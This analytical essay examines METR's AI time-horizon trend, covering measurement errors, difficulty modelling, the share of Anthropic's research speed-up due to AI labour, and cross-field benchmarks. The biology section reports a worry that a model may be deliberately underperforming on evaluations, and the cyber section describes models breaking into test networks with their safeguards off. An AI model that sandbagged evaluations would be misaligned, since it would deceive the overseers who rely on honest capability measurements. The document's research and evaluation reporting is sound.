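
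Even random errors of this size inflate the longest measured horizons. If many tasks really take eight hours and the estimates vary widely, some will be rated at 20 or 30 hours. The tasks with the highest ratings therefore include a disproportionate number of overestimates, and a model that solves them is credited with too long a horizon.

Barry estimated the effect by adding further random errors to the task lengths, recording how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. This suggested that correcting for the errors would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though Barry could not rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%. The correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of models released before Opus 4.5.

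An error that raises only the newest horizons makes steady growth look like acceleration. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three and a half hours on the January tasks. Opus 4.6, released six months later, had a horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. One of Barry's adjusted figures for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, which would make the doubling time more than five months.

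### How a consistent error could imitate acceleration

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, was concerned that estimates of task length might be wrong in the same direction. Most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so consistently overestimating or underestimating how long they take humans could lead METR to misjudge how much the growth in time horizons accelerated in 2025.

Kwa did not think such errors would affect the long-run doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. That range contains about 13 doublings, so if METR rated long tasks at twice their true length, the one false doubling would change the average doubling time by only about 8%. The same error matters more over a short period. If the true horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, it doubles three times, or once every four months. If METR rates the eight-hour tasks at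 16 hours, it will record four doublings, or one every three months.

If METR overestimated the length of all long tasks by the same factor, the false acceleration would happen only once. If the factor grew with task length, the horizon could appear to keep accelerating. Suppose the true horizon doubles at a constant pace and METR's ratings are correct up to two hours. For each doubling to appear to take a tenth less time than the last (d = 0.9), METR would have to rate 6.5-hour tasks at 8 hours, 11-hour tasks at 16 hours and 26-hour tasks at 64 hours, which is 2.5 times their true length.

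Underestimating how long tasks take could instead hide real acceleration. If d were 0.9 and METR rated 64-hour tasks at 26 hours, its chart would show a straight line. Individual estimates are often wrong by this much. Errors on different tasks would partly cancel, but less so if the estimators shared a misconception about long projects.

### Whose working time counts

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in the human times. METR usually treats the average time of the successful attempts as exact, even when it comes from one or two people. Including the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the time horizons by only 14%. Separately, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than the typical professional. That would move every horizon by the same factor, so the trend wouldn't change.

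ErnestScribbler also accounted for failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, and this raised time horizons by 28–47%. The HCAST contributor gave an extreme example in which one task takes people one to ten hours and another takes one to 100 hours, but both could end up with about the same measured length if only the quicker people finish. Omitting failures may therefore make the longest tasks look closer in length than they are. But the effect on the trend looks small. Even if the correction were 28% for the weakest models and 47% for the strongest, it would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth between them.

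The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% throughout, which is good evidence that the average pace is about right, but weaker evidence about acceleration. If d is 0.9, each doubling takes only 10% less time than the one before, so an average over several years could stay almost the same even if growth had recently sped up.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If more skilled people did attempt them, the measured times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. METR would then be understating growth in time horizons, and if the gap widened with task length, growth could be accelerating without showing up in the measurements.

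Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, expects the opposite bias. He argues that METR recruited too few experts in each task's subject, and that experts would save the most time on long tasks, because very short ones leave little time to save. The true trend would then be flatter than METR's. He also objects that METR had only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from its own professional network, and that hourly pay rewarded slow work despite bonuses for speed.

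Witkin's evidence does not clearly show that human times are most inflated on the longest tasks. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which inflates the times for short tasks too. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart cannot be salvaged, since the doubling time is robust to many changes to the analysis. But he is right that METR's published confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times.

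Another way to deal with human failures is to compare AI models' success rate with people's at each task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. But the measure depends heavily on how often people fail long tasks, and METR gives these failures little weight because its participants had weak incentives to finish. Part of the faster growth may therefore come from people giving up out of boredom.

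### Whether difficulty levels off

If each doubling of task length began to add less difficulty for longer tasks, METR's formula could miss the change. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 study could detect it, because they estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the results themselves.

They used item-response theory, a set of methods that test designers use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each AI has an ability a and each task a difficulty θ, and the chance of success is

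p = σ(a − βθ)

The model uses a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, to relate a task's difficulty to the time it takes humans. Average difficulty can rise quickly, slowly or hardly at all as tasks get longer, but it cannot fall. METR's straight line is the special case in which difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. The model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and it treats repeated runs of one AI on one task as partly redundant.

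Nguyen and Fithian tested the model by fitting it to about four fifths of the 79 families of related tasks and predicting the results on the rest. The model did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which fall in the nearly flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two versions gave almost the same success curves.

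For tasks that take humans from half an hour to about 30 hours, the longest measured, difficulty rises by about the same amount each time the human time doubles, with no general slowdown as tasks approach a day of work. *BRIDGE* (2026) applied another item-response model to METR's tasks and several other benchmarks. For METR's tasks, it also found a nearly linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty.

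This is some of the most direct evidence against an easing that starts within a day of work. Random errors in the task lengths would tend to flatten the top of the curve, because the tasks rated longest are often shorter than their ratings. The curve did not flatten. Consistently underestimating the length of long tasks would have the opposite effect and could hide an easing. Experts estimated 29% of the human times in the study, including most of those for the longest tasks, so Cunningham's concern applies here too.

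The study does not cover tasks that take weeks, which the conjecture is about. Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason to expect the straight line to continue that far, and they think the next stretch could be unusually flat or unusually steep.

They also plotted the AIs' abilities without converting them into hours. After rescaling, the points almost exactly matched METR's time horizons. METR's chart may therefore be tracking general ability at software tasks, with hours mainly a convenient scale. If difficulty levelled off for tasks longer than a week, ability could keep rising steadily while the true time horizon jumped. Checks based on METR's straight line would not detect this, but a plot of difficulty against human time would if it included enough longer tasks with reliable times.

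### Longer tasks since November 2026

METR has begun adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should let METR measure reliably beyond its 16-hour limit, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". The open-ended tasks partly address the complaint that METR tests only tidy, well-specified problems.

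The new tasks do less to reduce the uncertainty in human times, because most of their lengths are also estimates. The limit Cunningham pointed out may matter more now, because acceleration would show up first on these tasks.

Timing people on long tasks would be expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of one successful attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. Ten such tasks with three successful attempts each would cost at least $240,000, not counting payments for failed attempts. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money, as many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

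### What counts as a month-long task

Longer tasks are also harder to define. Real projects involve other people, and Lee adds that a project's goals often change along the way and colleagues may disagree about whether the result was good. A longer programming exercise with a fixed specification would include none of this. If the exercise did include a manager, its designers would have to decide how much help the manager gives, and the measured horizon could depend heavily on that choice.

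Kwa says METR has never very precisely defined the range of work its tasks are meant to come from, so reasonable people could extend the set in different ways and get quite different trends. METR also tends to build tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in a year or two, so its expectations about AI influence what it measures. Human time is also not always a reliable guide to how hard a task is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

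For very long tasks, the doubling factor will therefore depend partly on which projects the designers choose. If year-long projects can be divided into week-long pieces, horizons could jump as soon as models can do a week of work reliably. The same models could show steady exponential growth, or slower growth, on projects where early decisions constrain everything that follows.

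## How much of the recent speed-up comes from AI research labour

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but measuring them more accurately would not show why. AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them. The claim does not cover any speed-up from this work, because it is about growth without much more AI research labour. Separating the effect of this labour from other causes requires data from inside a company, and METR got access to such data at Anthropic in 2026.

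### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic models.

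The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR did not test these models, but it knew their scores and when most Anthropic employees could start using them. From October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

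Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

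The public cannot check the 80% figure. METR could state its conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic gave a similar estimate in its public risk report in August, writing that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

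A simpler reading of the data is that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone could have argued this from the public models alone, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. Part of the doubling could therefore be a one-time gain.

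### From doubled progress to labour

AI must be speeding up researchers much more than it speeds up overall progress, because their labour is only one of several inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in three steps.

Cotra begins with effective compute, which grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and a the growth rate of algorithmic gains, both on a logarithmic scale, so effective compute grows at c + a. If that combined rate doubles while c stays the same, algorithmic gains must grow at 2(c + a) − c = 2a + c. This is three times a if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times a if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

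Her next step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use for production that needs several inputs:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ Lᵅ · C¹⁻ᵅ

Here L is effective research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and α is the weight on labour. Cotra weights labour and computing power equally, so α is 0.5. If C stays on its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

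The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Suppose a company's staff doubles every year (an invented figure), its computing power triples, and this is just enough to sustain the old pace. With equal weights on labour and computing power, research input grows by a factor of √(2 × 3), or about 2.4, each year. To sustain twice the old pace, research input has to grow sixfold a year. Computing power still only triples, so effective labour has to grow twelvefold. Hiring doubles it, and AI has to supply the remaining factor of six. An uplift of 4 at the start would then have to reach almost 10 after half a year. Cotra's estimate for today is also about 10, though she calls it very uncertain.

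Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, who would get in one another's way. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 12 on average, which is close to her figure.

Such polls are poor evidence, and METR treated this one as very loose. In an earlier METR trial, AI made software developers about 20% slower, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) had also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

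### Testing the calculation

The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour and on how computing power for experiments changed. Greenblatt has suggested a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts those weights but questions whether compute stayed on its earlier trend. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, and the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Labour and compute then rise together, and doubling both is enough to double algorithmic progress. The table also includes a higher weight on labour for comparison.

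| Assumption | Labour uplift if algorithmic progress is 2 times faster | Labour uplift if it is 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.5 on labour (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Weight 0.55 on labour (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Weight 0.7 on labour | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Research compute rises with uplift (Tadepalli) | 2 | 3 |

METR's finding about compute covers only training runs. A company can give more compute to experiments without making its training runs grow faster, so the finding does not settle how much of the speed-up comes from AI research labour.

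Kwa (2026) used code output to make a separate estimate. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped only with that half, their total output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83. The result barely changes if code and other research work are close substitutes, or if each is of little use without the other. In the second case, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code, which would have freed researchers' time for their other work.

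Kwa's bigger worry was that AI may write more lines for the same function, or write programs that nobody would have bothered with before. If code now took 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the uplift would be only about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's final estimate was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though he noted that others at METR disagreed. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.5 would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

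That was for the spring, and the amount of code was rising quickly, from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. An uplift above 2.5 by October is therefore easy to believe, but Cotra's 10 requires that AI helped a great deal with work other than coding, or that a shortage of computing power for experiments held researchers back.

Greenblatt's earlier estimate was much lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed, with low confidence, that AI was making Anthropic's employees about 1.55 times as productive. On his own weights, this would make research only about 1.3 times as fast. METR's assessment makes that look too low for October, unless other causes explain most of the acceleration.

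### The feedback loop in three parts

A large rise in research labour does not by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: AIs with a higher ECI provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI.

Davidson now thinks AI capability affects the amount of AI research labour much more strongly than he thought before the assessment, because a moderate rise in ECI brought a large increase in labour.

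Davidson is more cautious about the link from labour to total effort. Some economists expect limited computing power to hold research back almost completely, however much labour there is. Davidson thinks Anthropic's progress rules out this extreme view, since labour accelerated, compute did not, and progress still roughly doubled. But compute could become a bottleneck later. Tadepalli's argument also weakens the inference, because if experiments received more computing power as labour rose, the doubling is weaker evidence of what labour could do alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If Anthropic can go on buying chips, that would be true whether the doubling came from labour alone or also from extra computing power for experiments.

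The link from effort back to ECI is the closest to an inherent effect. Davidson thinks progress became somewhat easier for reasons other than greater effort, such as reinforcement learning. Someone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up has to explain it another way, perhaps by concluding that each unit of effort now achieves more.

That would still not confirm the claim about time horizons. Raising the ECI could take less effort while each doubling of the horizon still required the same rise in ECI. Inherent superexponential growth requires long tasks to get relatively easier as models become more capable, which Davidson's loop does not cover.

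### Reinforcement learning, compute and hiring

Companies can also speed up progress without help from AI. The best-supported example is reinforcement learning, which they expanded rapidly from 2024 to train reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that after two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times as long as after two years of doubling every seven months, the old pace. It adds that companies got this gain without increasing their spending on compute faster than before.

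In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributed Anthropic's acceleration to reinforcement learning as well. The highest ECI among all models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's own scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were not good enough then, and nostalgebraist sees no clear reason to attribute Anthropic's to them.

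This is a serious alternative, especially for late 2025, when METR also thought that other factors mattered a lot. It is less convincing for October 2026, because AI was by then writing much of Anthropic's code, which should have had some effect on research. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that is not strong evidence that AI labour caused it, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. METR credits AI with most of the current acceleration, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust its judgement.

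If reinforcement learning caused the whole speed-up, the speed-up should fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that, if the effect ended soon, it would have given the long-term trend a one-time boost of less than a year. Horizons are already further ahead than that. If they had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, they would have reached about eight hours in November 2026. The measured 27 hours is about a year ahead of this, even without counting any gains from 2024. Some of the extra gain may come from AI labour, and some from the effect of reinforcement learning lasting longer than expected.

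Growth in computing power explains much of the long-run trend but explains a change in pace poorly. *METR Time Horizons* cites Whitfill and colleagues' finding that compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year and that time horizons had grown at the same rate. This finding is the basis for expecting longer doubling times if compute growth slows. Horizons have since grown about tenfold a year without a matching change in compute. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Steady fourfold growth would speed up progress only if earlier progress had depended on slower growth or if the company changed how it used the compute.

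Tadepalli thinks Anthropic shifted compute towards experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive. If labour and research compute rose by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain under Greenblatt's weights, and AI's share of the whole acceleration falls from METR's 80% to about 44%. But on this account, Anthropic would have had less reason to shift compute if AI labour had not risen. METR's higher share may therefore be more relevant to a question about growth without that labour, even if Tadepalli is right about how much each input contributed.

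Hiring may also have contributed to the speed-up, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Hiring at the usual rate is compatible with the condition "without much more AI research labour", but a large expansion of staff is not. METR had data on headcount, but the public cannot tell how much of the speed-up METR attributed to hiring.

### The faster trend that began in 2024

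AI labour cannot explain most of the faster growth that began in 2024. At that time, the leading models could do only short tasks on their own, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. The METR trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down took place in early 2025, after horizons had started to grow faster.

Code output gives a rough estimate of AI's contribution. By the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's contributors were producing 2.5 times as much code as before. If coding had been half their work and AI helped with nothing else, their productivity rose by a factor of about 1.6, which under Greenblatt's weights made research 1.3 times as fast. Progress must be 1.75 times as fast to shorten the doubling time from seven months to four. AI labour was therefore too small a factor to explain that change even at the end of 2025, and it must have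 been smaller still in 2024.

Faster research also takes time to produce a better model. A researcher who used AI to speed up an experiment in late 2025 could have affected models released in 2026, but not those that had already made the trend steeper.

There seem to have been two speed-ups. The first began in 2024 and came mostly from reinforcement learning and other improvements in training, so it would count as growth without much more AI research labour. But a single drop in the doubling time doesn't make growth inherently superexponential. AI labour probably contributed a lot to the second speed-up, at Anthropic during 2026.

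### A rough counterfactual

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). If the same factor applied to time horizons, the current doubling time of 3.6 months would be about 6.1 months (1.7 × 3.6) without AI's contribution.

The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The rows that use METR's 80% apply it on a logarithmic scale.

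| Assumption | Speed-up due to AI | Doubling time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues' estimate | 1.7 | 6.1 months |
| Progress 1.3 times as fast, 80% due to AI | 1.2 | 4.4 months |
| Progress 3 times as fast, 80% due to AI | 2.4 | 8.7 months |
| Progress twice as fast, 44% due to AI (Tadepalli) | 1.4 | 4.9 months |

The central doubling time of 6.1 months is close to the old trend of seven. If the horizon kept doubling at this pace from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach a work-year in early 2030 and a decade of work in autumn 2031. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9), the horizon would reach a work-year in spring 2029 and a decade of work in early 2030, and would become infinite in December 2031, at the end of the five-year window.

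An inherent effect would therefore matter more in this slower scenario, bringing a decade-long horizon forward by about 20 months, compared with 11 months at the present pace. Even without extra AI labour, models would probably reach horizons of weeks on real work before the end of 2031. On the harshest conversion used earlier, in which a week of real work corresponds to 18 weeks on METR's tests, they would do so in late 2029. That would leave only about two years for the conjectured effect to operate.

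### Why the ECI result does not give a doubling time

The correction that gives 6.1 months probably removes too much of the speed-up, because the 3.6-month doubling time may describe a period when AI's contribution was mostly smaller than it is now. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026. Correcting for that factor instead would give a doubling time of 4.3 months. A proper correction would use AI's contribution while each model was in development, which nobody outside the companies knows.

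METR estimated a smaller speed-up, of 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers rather than only Anthropic's. It suggested that the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If 80% of this smaller speed-up came from AI, the doubling time without AI's contribution would be about 4.7 months.

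The measured time horizons also suggest that the doubling did not fully carry over. During METR's comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, the longest horizon was already doubling about every four months. Progress at twice that rate would have cut the doubling time to about two months, well below the 3.6 months that METR reported in November. The change in METR's tasks makes this comparison rough, but the gap is large.

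When one company overtakes another, the combined trend can steepen even if neither company has changed pace. Todd describes this effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of total revenue rose, growth in the total increased from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The longest time horizon could also start growing faster if a company whose models improve faster takes the lead.

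The main problem is converting ECI points into time horizons. If every additional point multiplied the time horizon by the same factor, doubling the growth rate of the ECI would halve the horizon's doubling time. But the claim of an inherent effect implies that this factor eventually grows, so that the same gain in general ability adds more doublings when tasks are already long. Using a fixed conversion therefore assumes that the claim is false. Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on the ECI would not show how horizons of months or years will grow.

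### A condition that no longer holds

The claim assumes that AI research labour does not rise much, but at Anthropic it already has. Kwa estimated that AI had made researchers about 2.5 times as productive for the spring, and Cotra estimated about 10 times for the autumn. Even the low end of Kwa's range for wordier code is close to a doubling. OpenAI has not had a comparable outside assessment, but Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings are consistent with what both companies have said about their own progress.

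The claim is therefore now largely counterfactual. It describes how horizons would grow if the leading companies had kept research labour near its 2024 or 2025 level, and none of them is likely to test this. If horizons grow faster than exponentially over the next few years, researchers will have to estimate how much of the acceleration would have happened without the additional labour.

Better data from the companies would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates its computing power. With several years of such figures, researchers could compare each doubling of the time horizon with the labour and compute behind it.

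## Test results in AI research compared with other kinds of work

AI may become able to do long projects in AI research before it can do them in other fields. The usual argument is that AI companies change direction so quickly that few of their projects last much more than a year, and probably most last less than six months. If the work also splits easily into smaller tasks, an AI that can do weeks of it may need little more ability to do the rest. The people who make this argument are not very sure of it, because they are guessing at project lengths from outside the companies, and because AI's skills differ so much from people's that human experience may be a poor guide.

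If AI research projects are short, AI can do all of them sooner, but its time horizon need not grow any faster. At the present pace, the horizon would reach a six-month project (1,000 hours) about 16 months before a ten-year project. The horizon in AI research would grow faster than exponentially only if dividing the work made each doubling easier than the last. Tests would support this if the doubling time kept falling in AI research but stayed the same in other kinds of work.

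Nobody has compared AI performance on AI research with AI performance on other kinds of work for projects that last months. Existing tests cover tasks that take seconds to days, so they can only show whether AI research already differs from other work.

### Levels and growth rates across fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) derives time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, mostly using published scores. When scores were available for each task, or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, METR fitted its usual curve to them. The other benchmarks had only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the steepness of the curve, so METR assumed the same steepness as on its own tasks and found the horizon that would produce that score.

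For example, suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take 40. A model that scores 50% would have a horizon of 20 minutes, and one that scores 70% would have a horizon of about 58 minutes. The second horizon is longer than any task in the benchmark, so that estimate depends heavily on the assumed steepness.

In software, science questions and mathematics contests, time horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For visual computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system, which METR measured by a different method, took about 20 months to double.

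If horizons in two fields grow at the same rate, the field with the shorter horizon stays behind by a fixed amount of time. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, or almost two years at four months each, and METR found that computer use was about two years behind. If a field's horizon grows more slowly, the field falls further behind. For example, if two fields start with equal horizons, and one horizon doubles every four months and the other every 20, the first will be 16 times as long as the second after 20 months.

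Neither kind of gap is evidence of inherent superexponential growth, which requires the doubling time within a field to keep shrinking. METR found that growth in every field was consistent with an exponential or something slightly faster. AI research did not stand out, since time horizons on METR's own software and research tasks grew at a rate in the middle of the group, while those on contest mathematics doubled faster, about every three months.

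A single weakness may explain some of the short horizons. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of failures on their computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. If inaccurate clicking were the only problem, improving it would raise the horizon once, and growth could then return to its old rate. But models also had short horizons on WebArena, where they could read the underlying structure of a web page, so clicking is probably only part of the explanation. METR had too few fields of this kind to tell whether their horizons would catch up. Physical work may be even further behind. In its note on limitations, METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

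In video understanding, a video's length had little effect on accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. The effect was probably small because a question about a long video doesn't need many more steps than a question about a short one. This long time horizon did not make the model superhuman, since it still got a third of the questions about 30- to 60-minute videos wrong.

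METR concluded that a time horizon may be the wrong measure for video. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. If very long research projects also turned out to be barely harder than long ones, the same rule could exclude them. The first sign of the inherent effect might then be that METR could no longer calculate a horizon for a set of tasks.

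METR expects all of these benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same fields. The benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for companies to train models on similar tasks. They also cover few occupations. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly don't test.

### Which measures sped up

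In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for changes in the growth rate. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier results on each of four measures, and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. Growth had sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's 50% time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, but not on the fourth measure, which was based on WeirdML.

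Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, best fit the three measures that sped up. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. For time horizons, this means two exponential trends with a single change of pace between them. Some curves that keep accelerating also fit well, so the study does not rule them out.

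Epoch AI points out that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where AI companies have deliberately tried to improve their models. A computer can check the answers in both fields, so companies can use reinforcement learning to train models in these fields. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

These results don't suggest that AI research is a special case. Mathematics, a different kind of work, sped up too. WeirdML, the only one of the four measures made up entirely of machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. One would expect the opposite if AI research were speeding up more than other work. However, WeirdML is weak evidence about research inside AI companies because it is an unusual test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code.

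### Newer results from other fields

Newer results in other fields are mostly test scores, which measure how good models are but not how quickly their time horizons are growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both models solved it with their cyber safeguards turned off.

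Models have also done very well in theoretical physics. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, cites a test of 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of them correctly, at an average cost of under $3. On the curve used earlier, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete only about 74% of eight-hour software tasks. The comparison is rough, but it probably understates the physics result, because METR measures task length by how long people new to a project take, and they would be slower than a world expert.

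Progress in biology looks less steady. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but finds mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that scores on OpenAI's high-level biology tests fell slightly, but he worries that the model might be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and AI self-improvement. These ratings refer to different dangers, so they don't show which ability is growing fastest.

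AISI's result doesn't show much about fields far from software, because cybersecurity is close to software and METR already includes it in its tasks. The physics result is better evidence that models can do long technical work outside AI research. Both tests had a clear criterion for success, which was breaking into the network in the cybersecurity test and getting the right answer in the physics test.

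### Judgement within AI research

AI research includes work with clear criteria for success and work without them. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

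Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", though apparently an evaluation can be close to the bar without METR's staff finding it useful. Nobody can turn these ratings into a doubling time.

Claude Mythos 5 showed the same contrast within a single model. In June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

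*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a more specific kind of judgement, the ability to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, selected for strong confidence and agreement among the researchers. Claude Fable 5 picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers.

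Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

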